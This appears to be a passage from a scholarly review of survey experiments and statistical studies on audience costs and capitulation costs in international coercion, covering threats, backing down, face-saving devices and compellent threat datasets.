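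Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with about 3,000 people in each country. In all seven, respondents on average approved less of the leader who backed down than of the one who stayed out. According to the supplement to their article, *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, the average drop in approval was 0.66 on a seven-point scale, ranging from 0.29 in India to 0.91 in Germany. The drop in the United States was 0.64, compared with 1.36 in Kertzer and Brutger's earlier comparison, which had 451 American participants. The direction of the effect is about as well established as anything in this field, but its size is less certain, and the early experiments may have overstated it.

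Bassan-Nygate and colleagues followed Kertzer and Brutger in splitting the loss of approval into a part due to belligerence (threatening and fighting) and a part due to inconsistency. Threatening and fighting lowered approval in two countries, raised it in three and made no clear difference in two, and the average effect across all seven was close to zero. Inconsistency must therefore account for nearly all of the average loss. But hawks and doves react differently, which the average doesn't show. A leader who depends on hawks gains support by making a threat and then has more to lose by dropping it, so a target would have good reason to take his threats more seriously.

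The split is imperfect because the inconsistency part compares a leader who went to war with one who didn't, so it also reflects what people think of the war. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, avoided this by comparing leaders who did the same thing after saying different things. They reasoned that people who value consistency should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. In the summer of 2014 they recruited 2,226 Americans online and gave them a story much like Tomz's. The table shows the share who approved of the president.

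| What the president said first | Then stayed out | Then used force |
|---|---|---|
| He promised to stay out | 51% | 41% |
| He threatened to use force | 29% | 53% |

A president who stayed out did 22 points worse if he had threatened force, and one who fought did 12 points worse if he had promised not to. The second result is the better answer to Kertzer and Brutger's objection, because dislike of threats cannot explain why people gave a lower rating to a president who had made none.

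The estimated loss of support for breaking a promise to stay out is less reliable than the one for abandoning a threat. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021 and found that a president who abandoned a threat again lost support, but one who broke a promise to stay out did not. If the later result is right, the public may object more to retreat than to inconsistency in general. Levy and colleagues suggest that a broken promise of peace might bother people less because they may hear "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now", or assume that the president has learned something new.

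People's own explanations are consistent with both readings. Levy and colleagues note that 72% of respondents in Tomz's survey attributed their disapproval to the president saying one thing and doing another. The figure falls to 61% when those who thought him incompetent for misreading the situation are excluded. In their own experiment, backing out of a threat raised the share of people who called the president incompetent by more than 30 points, and did as much damage to his country's reputation and the credibility of his future promises. Breaking a promise to stay out hurt his credibility just as badly but raised the share who called him incompetent by only 8 points.

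Nomikos and Sambanis (2019), in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, add incompetence to the things that earlier scenarios had mixed together. For a leader who wants to tie his hands, though, voters' reason for penalising him matters less than whether he can avoid the penalty by carrying out the threat. If they would think him incompetent only for backing down, that judgement ties his hands just as effectively as a dislike of broken promises does.

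Levy and colleagues also tested the effect of giving the president an excuse. Some participants read that he dropped his threat after new information suggested that fighting was not in the national interest, and that military experts agreed. Approval in this group was 65%, compared with 29% without the excuse and 51% when he stayed out from the start. Instead of an audience cost, backing down with the excuse brought a 14-point gain over staying out.

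Trager and Vavreck had tested a weaker justification, in which the president said only that using force was not in American interests at the time and that he would rely on diplomacy. This did not reduce the penalty at all, probably because their respondents had only the president's word, while Levy's were told of the new information and the experts' agreement as facts. A real president can expect his opponents to dispute the information and to find experts who disagree.

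### Whether the threatened country notices

An audience cost can make a threat more believable only if the target knows about it. Some historians doubt that Khrushchev thought much about Kennedy's political position at home in 1962, even though Fearon used Kennedy's televised speech to illustrate the theory. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, therefore reversed Tomz's experiment by making Americans the threatened side and asking them how the threatening country's people would judge its leader.

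In October 2025, researchers gave 1,404 Americans a story set in 2035 in which an unnamed Country A objects to an American military base in a neighbouring rival state. In one version its leader makes no threat, and in the other he threatens to remove the base by force if the United States does not withdraw. The United States says that the base will stay, and in both versions Country A does nothing. The researchers also varied whether Country A was a democracy or a dictatorship. They randomly placed the dispute in Europe or the Middle East, because otherwise people might have pictured the democracy as European and the dictatorship as Middle Eastern.

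Respondents first judged how likely Country A was to attack if the Americans stayed, since this question would make little sense once they knew the threat was empty. They then learned that Country A had not attacked, and said whether they thought its people approved of how their leader had handled the situation.

After the empty threat, the share of respondents who thought that Country A's people approved was 28.6 percentage points lower than when the leader had made no threat. Takei and colleagues conclude that people in a target state correctly perceive the coercer's audience costs. However, Country A is fictional, so the experiment could not compare respondents' perceptions with its citizens' actual views. It shows that Americans expect foreigners to react to an empty threat much as people in many countries do when researchers ask them about their own leaders.

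The expected loss was 27.1 points for the democracy and 30.0 for the dictatorship. If people judged the two alike, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than half the time (*p* = 0.579). The *p*-value implies a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so the true loss could still be some seven points larger for the democracy or thirteen points larger for the dictatorship. The result does count against a large democratic advantage, which one would expect from Fearon's suggestion that democracies signal more clearly. Takei and colleagues also cite experiments in China and Russia which suggest that audience costs exist under dictatorships too.

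The threat raised the share of people who expected an attack by 21.8 points when the democracy made it and 23.7 when the dictatorship did, again with no significant difference. Takei and colleagues infer that both kinds of leader can tie their hands. But they did not test whether respondents believed the threat because they expected the leader to be punished at home for dropping it. A threat is also a sign that the other government cares about the issue, which could make an attack seem more likely even if its leader had nothing to fear at home.

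In *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, Takei (2024) asked 1,203 American citizens to judge how willing a country in a crisis was to fight. The study was a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a situation at once to estimate how much each one matters. Both public and private threats made people think the country was more likely to stand firm, but public threats had a slightly larger effect. The effect of public threats also depended on domestic conditions, and Takei concludes from this that audience costs were behind the extra credibility.

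If so, audience costs seem to add rather little to a threat's credibility, and most of it must come from elsewhere. Americans expect a leader to lose a lot of support for an empty threat, yet they find a threat nearly as believable when he makes it in private, where his public cannot see him drop it. This supports Kurizaki's argument for private threats, since secrecy will be worthwhile more often if a coercer loses less credibility by it. However, the people in Takei's experiment were outside observers, and a government deciding whether to surrender something valuable may be harder to convince.

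### How far the results carry over to real crises

Respondents in these experiments read only a few sentences about the threat, whereas in a real crisis people hear about it over days or weeks from journalists and politicians who disagree about what it meant. Trager and Vavreck acknowledge that presidents probably have less precise control over their audience costs than the experiment implies, since rivals and the media also influence how the public sees a retreat.

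Some survey respondents think of real countries even when a scenario uses invented ones. *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments* reports that about 20% of respondents in a study covering Brazil, China, Sweden, Japan and Ukraine thought of specific countries despite encouragement not to. Some of what looks like a general reaction to empty threats may therefore be a reaction to a particular rival.

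A leader can also lose approval without losing office. Researchers usually ask respondents whether they approve of how he handled this one crisis, and someone who says no may still vote for him because of the economy or his party. Respondents also answer within minutes of reading the story, so the experiments don't show how long the damage lasts. Politicians clearly think timing matters. In 1971 Henry Kissinger advised President Nixon to delay ending the Vietnam War so that any bad consequences would come too late to affect the 1972 election.

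Most of the respondents were ordinary citizens. Takei and colleagues defend this choice by noting that few officials agree to take part, which makes small effects hard to detect. They also cite earlier research in which members of the Israeli parliament judged other countries' resolve much as the American public did.

In 2006 Tomz and three of his students interviewed 75 members of the British House of Commons, 47 of whom took part in a version of his experiment. Of those who read that the prime minister had made an empty threat, 59% expected most British voters to disapprove, compared with 15% when he had stayed out. With so few politicians, the gap could be anywhere from 19 to 66 points, but even the low end suggests that leaders expect a penalty. They may overestimate it, since slightly less than half the public disapproved of the empty threat in Tomz's American survey.

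Tomz also asked the British politicians whether a democratic leader or a dictator was more likely to lose power after backing down. Of those asked, 46% chose the democrat, 32% chose the dictator and 22% saw no difference. Some politicians argued that a dictator has nobody to share the blame with and depends on looking strong. Others said he has more to fear from losing power, because he may well be killed. Approval ratings do not measure that difference in what leaders have to fear. Takei and colleagues asked only what the people of Country A would think, and under a dictatorship the people may have no way to act on their opinion.

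All these experiments are about the leader who makes the threat. The 16 points in Tomz's survey and the 22 in Levy's are audience costs, and they can't be used to estimate the capitulation cost for a target's leader. To measure that, researchers have to put respondents on the side that receives the threat and have their leader give in.

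## Survey experiments on leaders who give in, and on ways to soften the cost

Researchers have paid much less attention to the public of a threatened state. *Stand up like a Taiwanese*, an article on how people in Taiwan respond to Chinese pressure, notes that most work on coercion looks at leaders or whole states. Studies that do look at ordinary citizens usually focus on those of the coercing state.

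A threat can turn a target's public against compliance in two ways. People may think worse of a leader who concedes, which raises the capitulation cost *k*. They may also think better of a leader who fights, which lowers *w*, the harm he expects from refusing. The few experiments on the target's side have found signs of both effects.

### Why an attack can harden the target

In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) call it "provocation" when a threat or an attack makes the target more willing to fight. A demand alone can seem to have this effect. When French officials demanded bribes from American diplomats in the XYZ Affair of the 1790s, the American public was furious and took up the slogan "Millions for defense but not one cent for tribute".

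Such cases are hard to interpret. American support for war with Japan jumped after Pearl Harbor, perhaps because people felt that their country's honour was at stake. But they may have been willing all along to fight if Japan attacked. They may also have concluded from the attack that Japan was more hostile than they had thought, or they may not have wanted the sailors to have died for nothing.

To separate these explanations, Dafoe and colleagues recruited 1,761 Americans online in February 2016 and described the dispute between the United States and China over American military flights in the East China Sea. They randomly gave each person one of five versions of what happened next.

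| What respondents read | Share willing to use force to back American claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 40% |
| A Chinese plane made several close passes and nearly hit an American one | 46% |
| A Chinese plane made close passes and hit the American one on the third, killing the pilot | 58% |
| China shot down an American plane, killing the pilot | 64% |
| An American pilot died when his plane crashed in a storm on a routine patrol | No clear change from 40% |

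The shooting also raised the share who would accept at least a low risk of war from 42% to 58%, and the share who would accept some further American military deaths from 27% to 38%. Dafoe and colleagues told half the respondents that the United States was militarily stronger than China in the area and the other half that it was weaker. The shooting had six to ten times as much effect as this information, so people seem to have cared more about what China had done than about who would win.

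The storm version is the best evidence against the idea that people simply want to make up for a loss. The pilot died serving the same policy in the same place, but his death did not make respondents more willing to fight. The two versions with close passes test whether people had learned something about China. Both describe equally reckless flying, and whether the planes collide is a matter of chance. Respondents rated China's intentions and military strength about the same in both, but support for force was 12 points higher after the collision. Respondents also became more willing to accept economic costs, although the changes in their tolerance for deaths and for the risk of war were too small to be sure of.

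Dafoe and colleagues conclude that honour and reputation offer the most persuasive explanation. They use "reputation" to mean a practical worry that a country that backs down once will face more challenges, and "honour" to mean the feeling that an injury must be answered, whatever the practical results. Woodrow Wilson made the argument about reputation before the United States entered the First World War, warning that accepting "a single abatement of right" would bring further humiliations.

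The reasons respondents gave fit honour somewhat better than reputation. After the shooting or the collision, they put much more weight on punishing China and honouring the dead pilot, while their concern for America's reputation rose less clearly. They also put less weight on the risk of war, though avoiding a deadly conflict remained their main concern overall. Dafoe and colleagues do not try to separate the two motives, partly because a country may benefit from a reputation for being touchy about its honour.

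Hiding a concession from other governments should help a leader save face if people worry about reputation, but people who feel insulted may want the other side to withdraw the insult. Dafoe and colleagues describe an apology as a way for the target to save face, and list incidents in which costly public apologies reduced tension, including Japan's sinking of the American gunboat *Panay* in 1937. They did not test an apology in their experiment.

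The experiment does not measure a capitulation cost, because no leader in it gives in. Its clear results also concern deaths, whereas a coercer that issues an ultimatum may not have harmed anyone yet. The near miss, the version closest to pressure without harm, raised support for force by only 6 points, which could easily be chance with about 350 people in each group. A coercer that wants compliance therefore has a strong reason to avoid killing anyone while it waits for an answer.

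### The terms of a deal and the tone of the demand

Gottfried and Trager (2016) give a better estimate of the capitulation cost in *A Preference for War*. In the summer of 2012 they told 2,500 American adults about a dispute with Russia over a resource-rich part of the Arctic. Some read that the Russian leader wanted to settle it through negotiations involving the international community. Others read that he had said the area was Russia's by right and that Russia would enforce its rights on the battlefield if the talks did not respect them.

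The dispute then ended in one of thirteen ways. In eleven versions the two countries divided the territory peacefully, with the American share ranging from nothing to all of it in steps of 10%. In the other two they fought a war that killed about 1,500 soldiers on each side, and the winner took all the territory.

| Outcome | Approval of the president after a moderate Russian statement | Approval after an aggressive one |
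|---|---|---|
| A peaceful deal giving the United States less than half | 38% | 32% |
| A war that the United States won | 28% | 46% |
| A war that the United States lost | About 24% | About 18% |

The top row compares presidents who gave up the same territory with and without a prior threat, so the 6.7-point gap is close to a pure capitulation cost. The gap is rather small and uncertain, with a *p*-value of 0.028 that implies a range of roughly 1 to 13 points. The terms of the deal mattered far more, as moving from 40% of the territory to an equal split raised the president's approval by 29 points.

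The threat had a larger effect on what people thought of fighting. It raised approval of a victorious war by 18 points, while the change for a lost war was too small to distinguish from chance. Based on the figures in the table, a president who has received the threat can expect approval of about 18% if he fights and loses, and about 46% if he wins. With a 40% chance of victory, his expected approval is about 29%, roughly what he would get by accepting a fifth of the territory. If his chances are better than that, war would bring him more approval than that deal. After the moderate statement, even certain victory would bring him only 28%, less than any of the peaceful deals.

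Nearly all of the extra support for a victorious war came from Democrats. About 55% of Republicans approved of the war whatever the Russian leader had said, but approval among Democrats rose by more than 40 points when he had been aggressive. The threat mostly won over people who would otherwise have disliked the war, and a leader seeking support for a concession would need some of those people.

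Still, approval is only one of a president's concerns, and a war between two nuclear powers could kill far more than the 1,500 people who died on each side in the story. Respondents might have judged the president differently if the story had mentioned a risk to American cities.

Gottfried and Trager also found that approval was higher for an equal split (80%) than when the United States got everything (66%). They had made both countries' claims ambiguous so that an equal split would seem fair. But a compellent demand usually concerns something the target already has, such as territory or a weapons programme, and the target's public may think it fair to keep all of it. Gottfried and Trager add that people in a weaker state might react differently to threats from a stronger one.

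A coercer can moderate its public tone without changing its demands, and might do so by making the threat in private. Gottfried and Trager note that their results fit Kurizaki's argument for private threats. The target's leader would still have to defend the terms, but he would not have to explain why he accepted them from someone publicly threatening him.

### Giving the public a reason

Most experiments on softening audience costs use scenarios based on Tomz's, in which a leader abandons his own threat. They can suggest what might work for the leader of a threatened state, but his problem is different because he has to explain why he did what a foreign government told him to do.

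A leader can justify a retreat by saying that circumstances have changed. In *When Backing Down is the Right Decision*, Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) found that an American president who abandoned a threat lost less support if he said new information had changed his mind. Citing new information also helped the president in the experiment by Levy and colleagues, but appealing only to the national interest did not help in Trager and Vavreck's. Voters seem to want a reason they did not already have, whereas any leader who retreats can appeal to the national interest.

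It is harder for a target's leader to justify backing down by citing new information. If he complies a few days after a public ultimatum, his opponents can say that he simply gave in to the threat. The excuse is more plausible if the public never heard the threat or if some time has passed since it was made. A government that controls the press can also better shield its explanation from challenge, a possibility that experiments on Chinese propaganda have explored.

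### Proposing the compromise oneself

A leader may also do better by proposing a compromise than by accepting one. In survey experiments on security and economic disputes, *The Power of Compromise* (Brutger 2020) found that leaders who proposed the compromise themselves could reduce or even eliminate the damage to their approval and reputation.

Liberals were more supportive of compromise, and Brutger concludes that Republican presidents have more freedom to make one. A Republican who compromises can count on some support from liberals who like the policy, while a Democrat has less to gain from conservatives. Respondents in Trager and Vavreck's experiment similarly favoured Republican presidents who kept the peace.

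Proposing a compromise might help a leader because speaking first makes him appear to be directing events, and his public has no foreign proposal to be suspicious of. People tend to think less of an offer because an opponent made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. If that tendency is at work, two governments could agree on the terms in private and let the target's leader announce them as his own plan.

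The coercer would have to keep quiet about where the plan came from, and would lose the credit for forcing a concession. The target's leader can present a compromise as an exchange, because each side gets something. But if the coercer insists on all its demands, the leader can still announce the terms first, though people may well recognise them as the coercer's.

### Help from the opponent

The opponent can influence how a public judges a retreat even if the leader says nothing. Quek (2021), in *Untying Hands*, studied what happens when one state ties its hands with a threat and its opponent tries to untie them by making it easier for the leader to back down.

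In the American version of the experiment, about 1,500 people read that a country had invaded its neighbour and that the president had promised to push the invaders out. The invasion continued, and the president did nothing. A control group read only this. Each other group read one extra sentence just before learning that the president had not sent troops.

The supplement to *Untying Hands* reports effects that can be converted into odds. A figure of 2 in the table means that the sentence doubled the odds of a more favourable answer, compared with the control group.

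| Extra sentence | Approval of the president | Opinion of what he did to America's reputation |
|---|---|---|
| The invader threatened to make intervention very costly | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| The invader promised to cooperate on regional stability after the war | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| The invader said that the conflict concerned only the two countries | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| The UN Secretary-General said that it would be inappropriate to intervene unilaterally | 1.7 | 1.7 |
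| Military experts said that intervention would be very costly | 1.7 | 1.4 |

If 30% of the control group approved, for example, odds ratios of 1.6 to 2.0 would correspond to approval of about 41% to 46%. All five sentences raised approval by more than chance would explain, but the differences between them are too small to show which worked best. The effects on reputation were also reasonably clear, except for that of the sentence claiming the conflict was nobody else's business.

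Such different statements had oddly similar effects. Perhaps respondents will accept almost any reason for staying out of a war. The experiment had no group that read an irrelevant sentence, which would have helped to test this. Every respondent also read that the president had made a threat, so there was no comparison group in which he stayed out from the start. The experiment therefore shows that the statements reduced disapproval, but not how much of the audience cost remained.

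The invader's threat had the most surprising effect. Quek found that it made a retreat more popular, while Gottfried and Trager found that a hostile statement made a poor deal less popular. The stakes may explain the difference. In Quek's story, the United States was deciding whether to join someone else's war, and the threat gave Americans another reason not to. In Gottfried and Trager's Arctic story, the Russian leader was threatening to take something the United States claimed for itself. If this explanation is right, a threat can serve as an excuse for dropping an optional commitment but feels like an insult when a country must give up something of its own. An AI leader's demand that a rival restrict its own programme would be the second kind of threat.

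### Repairing a reputation at home and abroad

Quek asked Americans how the president's actions had affected their country's reputation. But a reputation for resolve depends on what foreigners think, and they may not accept the same excuses.

Kohama, Quek and Tago (2024), in *Managing the Costs of Backing Down*, examined both audiences, a leader's own public and outsiders, in experiments in Japan about its real dispute with China. The strategies that reduced a leader's loss of support at home also reduced the damage his own public thought he had done to the country's reputation. They mostly did not reduce the damage to his reputation with outsiders.

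A country's own citizens may want to believe that their leader had a good reason for giving in, but foreigners have no such motive. A rival wants to know whether the country will give way under pressure, and an excuse that satisfies voters does not change the fact that it did.

So a justification is more useful to a leader who mainly fears losing the next election than to one who fears further demands from other governments. It may also give the second leader false confidence if he judges the foreign reaction by polls at home. Hiding the concession from other rivals could protect his reputation with them, but the coercer will still know about it.

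### When a country must give up something of its own

In Quek's experiment and the others based on Tomz's, the president declines to rescue a foreign country, and most respondents would lose nothing themselves. A target's leader usually has to give up something his own country holds, and the same ways of softening the cost may help him less. Taiwan, for example, still holds Kinmen, the island that Schelling called Quemoy. Chubb and Fu (2026) write in *Who would defend Kinmen and Matsu (and what is Wuchiu?)* that Chinese drills and paramilitary activity have revived the question of whether such small islands could set off a wider conflict, yet researchers know little about how people in Taiwan see the islands.

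Kinmen is inhabited and controlled by Taiwan's government, and people who would see its loss as a betrayal may not care what reason the leader gives. Ways of softening the domestic reaction can still work in a real dispute with a real adversary, since some of those that Kohama and colleagues tested did.

A justification may also tell people little they don't already know. An American who reads about an invented invasion has no prior opinion of it, so a sentence from military experts can change how they see it. People in Taiwan have heard about the danger of war with China for decades, and many who would find an argument about the damage a war would do persuasive may have accepted it long ago.

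Believing an assurance would also be riskier in a crisis over Kinmen than in Quek's story. Americans risked little by believing the invader's promise to cooperate after the war, but if China broke an assurance over Kinmen, its next demand could concern Taiwan itself. The assurance would also come from the government that had caused the crisis, which is the problem Pauly describes with promises from powerful coercers.

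Researchers could test these conjectures by giving respondents the same justification in two versions of a crisis, one over their own territory and one over an ally's. They could also vary whether the justification contained a new fact or only repeated a familiar argument.

### Devices that lack a test

None of these experiments examines secret concessions, the device that matters most for the missile trade of 1962. A concession that stays secret has no effect on public opinion, so there is nothing for a survey to measure. Researchers could measure how people react when a secret concession is revealed, but no experiment appears to have done so.

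A fairly simple experiment could test how people react when a secret concession comes out. Everyone would read that a leader had made the same concession under the same threat. In one version he announces it at the time, in another a newspaper reveals it a month later, and in a third it comes out after ten years. Comparing the first two would show how much the cover-up adds to the capitulation cost. The more it adds, the less risk of a leak a leader can accept. The third version would show whether people still care long after the crisis.

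Future experiments could also usefully vary who reveals the secret. Respondents may be angrier at the coercer if its leader boasts about the secret, and at the target's leader if the target's own officials leak it. They might be more forgiving if they read that the concession had prevented a war, which they would probably know in a real case.

Researchers have come closer to testing two other face-saving devices, third-party rulings and reciprocal concessions. The UN Secretary-General's statement in Quek's experiment resembles a third party's ruling, but it was only an opinion, and the president had not agreed in advance to follow it. For reciprocal concessions, India's World's *Is China-Taiwan Rapprochement Possible?* describes an April 2022 survey in Taiwan that showed 2,905 citizens hypothetical peace agreements combining concessions from both sides. For example, Taiwan might promise not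 to declare independence while China promised not to use force. That design can show which exchanges people would accept, but not how much support a leader would lose by agreeing to one under threat. Side payments, vague wording and delay have received even less attention.

Survey experiments on secret deals may do better to start with ministers, military officers and intelligence officials, who are likely to learn of a deal long before the public does.

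## What statistics on past crises show

Because of the selection effect, researchers using statistics on past disputes have mostly looked for audience costs indirectly, by examining how the other side responds to threats. Fearon suggested that elections make it easier for citizens to punish their leader, so a democratic leader who makes a public threat should be less likely to be bluffing. If foreign governments know this, they should resist threats from democracies less often.

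### Whether targets resist democracies less

An older idea, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, implies the opposite. Voters bear the burden of war, so an elected leader who starts one may lose office, and a target has reason to doubt that the leader will fight. Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, showed that counting crises or wars cannot show which idea is right, because the two ideas' predictions about how often democracies fight are too similar or too vague. Their predictions clearly differ only on how targets respond to threats.

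Schultz tested this on 1,654 disputes between 1816 and 1980 from the Militarized Interstate Dispute dataset, a standard record of occasions when one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. He counted a target as resisting if it took any military step of its own, even a threat. After allowing for military power, shared borders, alliances and the issue in dispute, he found that targets were almost a quarter less likely to resist (for example, 31% rather than 40%) when the state that acted first was a democracy. Being a democracy reduced resistance about as much as being a major power rather than a minor one.

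The result supports Fearon, but it depends on leaving out disputes during the two world wars. With those included, the effect is half as large and could easily be due to chance. Schultz also considered whether democracies simply choose targets that are unlikely to resist. He could test this only in part, and tentatively rejected it.

Gibler and Hutchison (2011), in *Territorial Issues, Audience Costs, and the Democratic Peace*, argue that democracies rarely face disputes over territory, which targets resist most, because their borders tend to be settled. Democratic leaders can choose which disputes to enter, and may choose those the public will support. When Gibler and Hutchison re-estimated Schultz's later results to account for this, democracies that challenged another state over territory did no better than other states, and often did worse.

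### Counting threats and compliance

Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, raised the more basic objection that the datasets used to show a democratic advantage contained few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind. The datasets also did not properly measure whether a threat had worked. In Schultz's data, for example, the initiating state sought no change in about 27% of cases. His measure also does not distinguish a target that ignored a demand and did nothing from one that obeyed.

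Sechser built a dataset to fix these problems. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) defines a compellent threat as an explicit demand, backed by a threat of force, that another state change the status quo in some material way. Sechser excluded threats between states already at war, threats against rebels or terrorist groups, and demands that the target could meet by doing nothing. In 1996, for example, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed islet and told each other to drop their claims, but the episode does not count because neither demanded a visible act. He included threats that look insincere in hindsight, because the target could not be sure of that at the time.

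Sechser found that few compellent threats carry an explicit deadline, since leaders like to keep their options open. Schelling had thought that such threats need one.

In 87 of the dataset's 210 episodes, or 41%, the target met the main substance of the demands. Sechser does not count an episode as a success if the coercer had to take what it wanted by force, as the United States and its allies did in Kuwait, or if the target later did what the coercer wanted for some other reason.

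| Type of threat | Number of threats | Share with full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| From a democracy | 65 | 40% |
| From any other state | 145 | 42% |
| Coercer followed it with a show of force | 162 | 50% |
| No show of force | 48 | 13% |
| Coercer spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Coercer did not spend more | 47 | 60% |
| Only the coercer had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18% |
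| Coercer had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |

Democracies did slightly worse than other states, and Downes and Sechser also concluded from these data that threats from democracies are no more effective. But the data include only 65 democratic threats, so the margin of error runs from about 12 percentage points in democracies' favour to 16 points against them. This is evidence against a large democratic advantage, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

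The figures on military strength are harder to explain, because a stronger coercer can do a target more harm, which ought to make compliance more attractive. Sechser argues that a strong coercer can also make further demands later, so the target has more reason to protect its reputation by resisting. That fits his bargaining model, but the figures are simple percentages that don't account for other differences between cases. Strong states may also demand more, or weak states may threaten stronger ones only when they are confident of success.

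Only 20 of the 242 pairs of coercer and target in these cases consisted of one major power threatening another. The count is of pairs because some episodes had several coercers.

### How the selection effect distorts the record

The selection effect is present even in a dataset that describes every threat accurately. An invented example shows how much it can distort estimates of audience costs.

Suppose that 200 leaders each have a grievance against a neighbour. If they abandoned a threat, 100 of them would lose 20 points of approval and the other 100 would lose 4 points. The average loss would be 12 points. In each group, 80 leaders would not fight if the neighbour refused, so any threat from them would be a bluff.

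1. Among the 80 potential bluffers with a high cost, only 4 take the risk. Among the 80 with a low cost, 60 do.
2. Half of the neighbours refuse, so 2 high-cost leaders and 30 low-cost leaders have to back down.
3. Together those 32 leaders lose 160 points, or 5 points each.

A scholar who studied every leader who backed down would estimate the audience cost at 5 points, less than half the true average. According to Gibler and Hutchison, Schultz argued in 2001 that the chance of observing an audience cost depends on its size, and that most studies would therefore underestimate these costs. There are also few retreats to study. Gibler and Hutchison describe an earlier sample of 1,463 disputes in which the initiating side backed down in 38 and the target in 85.

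Comparing how often threats succeed does not solve the problem, because targets can anticipate threats. Suppose that democracies and dictatorships each have 100 disputes, and that everyone knows a democratic leader cannot back down after making a threat. In 40 of the democracies' disputes, the target gives way before anyone makes a threat. The remaining 60 targets are the stubborn ones, and 24 of them (40%) comply when threatened. In the dictatorships' disputes, only 10 targets give way before a threat, and 38 of the other 90 (about 42%) comply when threatened.

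The democracies got their way in 64 disputes and the dictatorships in 48. Yet a dataset of threats would show success rates of 40% and 42%, the same as Sechser's. His figures would therefore look the same if the democratic advantage were real, though this doesn't show that it is.

Capitulation costs can also bias these statistics. A coercer that knows a foreign leader could not survive giving in may decide not to threaten him, or may ask for something smaller. Targets complied with 41% of threats, but these were only the threats that coercers thought worth making. The rate might have been lower if coercers had chosen their targets and demands at random.

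### Estimating audience costs from a model

In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco try to get around the selection effect by also using months without disputes as evidence. If a country rarely starts disputes, that may be evidence of how much backing down would hurt its leader. They need a model of how leaders choose in order to estimate this.

In their model, two countries are at peace (level 1), in a crisis (level 2) or at war (level 3). Each month, both choose at the same time whether to act peacefully, make a threat or attack, and the more hostile choice sets the level for the next month. A country pays its audience cost when

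*a*(rival) ≥ *s* > *a*(own),

where *s* is the current level and *a* is the level of each country's action. In a crisis, for example, a country pays if it acts peacefully while its rival keeps threatening. If both act peacefully, neither pays.

Both countries value next month at 90% of this month. A leader may accept the audience cost of backing down today if he expects a long peace to follow, but not if he expects another crisis soon. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco then looked for the set of audience costs, one per country, that would make the actual record most likely. They used monthly data on 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007, and about 95% of those months were peaceful. Earlier statistical work had usually assumed that more democratic countries have higher audience costs, whereas this method estimates each country's cost from the record.

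The estimates imply that leaders in every country studied suffer for backing down. Audience costs are higher in democracies on average, but their correlation with a country's democracy score is only 0.18. Countries with an international rival tend to have lower costs, perhaps because voters give a leader more freedom against a dangerous enemy. South Korea's estimated cost is close to North Korea's. Countries with a free press tend to have higher costs, although that link is weaker. Potter and Baum, who analysed 35 years of military disputes, similarly argue that voters learn of foreign policy blunders only in countries with both a strong opposition and widespread media.

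Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco then used the model to calculate what would happen if one country's audience cost rose. Each pair of countries appears in the table twice, once for each country.

| Effect of a higher audience cost for one country | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| It starts disputes more often | 81% |
| It backs down less often | 78% |
| Its rival backs down more often | 75% |
| Its rival starts disputes less often | 84% |
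| The two are at peace more of the time | 65% |

In the model, a leader who faces higher audience costs usually starts more disputes, because retreating is harder for him and his rival is therefore more likely to give way. Several earlier studies had found that such leaders avoid disputes. The rival also becomes more careful about provoking him, and in most pairs of countries this caution outweighs the leader's greater willingness to start disputes. If both countries' audience costs rise, 80% of pairs become more peaceful.

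Higher audience costs can make peace more or less likely, depending on the countries involved. Higher costs for Lebanon would make both Lebanon and Israel less likely to start a dispute, but the disputes that did break out would last three or four months longer. On balance, a one-unit rise in Lebanon's cost would cut the probability of peace by about 10 percentage points. For North and South Korea, a rise of about two units in both countries' costs would raise the probability of peace by 8 percentage points.

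These estimates combine audience costs, which a country incurs by abandoning its own threat, with the costs of giving in to another country's threat. This is because the model applies a cost for backing down whether a country began the dispute or was the target. Separating the two would have required more than two thousand extra parameters. The model also keeps each country's cost fixed throughout a dispute, so it can't be used to test Fearon's idea that the cost rises as a crisis goes on.

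The method also does not remove the selection effect completely. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco cannot estimate a cost for a country that had no disputes in the period, and some of those countries may have avoided disputes because their leaders would have lost the most by backing down. For the other countries, the estimates depend on the assumption that governments make choices roughly as the model describes.

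### Public and private messages in the Berlin crisis

If audience costs make threats believable, a public threat should convince the other side more than a private one. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, tested this using some 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, during which Khrushchev issued two ultimatums over the Western presence in West Berlin.

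Katagiri and Min used 3,977 State Department documents to track private messages, mainly cables reporting what Soviet officials had said in confidence. They tracked public messages through 10,715 American translations of broadcasts and press statements. They used another 3,726 documents from the White House to measure how worried American leaders were about Soviet resolve. They also listed 91 hostile acts from newspaper reports, including the building of the Berlin Wall and 81 occasions when the other side detained or stopped military convoys and transports.

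They split the documents into passages of about 300 words and classified around 1,900 by hand, according to whether they showed Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin. In the White House papers, they looked for signs that Americans perceived such willingness. They then trained a computer program on these examples and had it classify the rest. This let them check whether signs of concern in the White House became more common in weeks with more threats or hostile acts.

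Hostile acts had the largest effect. Over the long run, one more hostile act raised the number of worried White House documents by 12 to 15% of the weekly average. A private threat from a senior Soviet official raised it by 5 to 8%. A public threat from a senior official raised it by 2 to 3%, too little to distinguish from no effect. The weekly average was only about 2.5 documents, so even a hostile act made only a modest difference.

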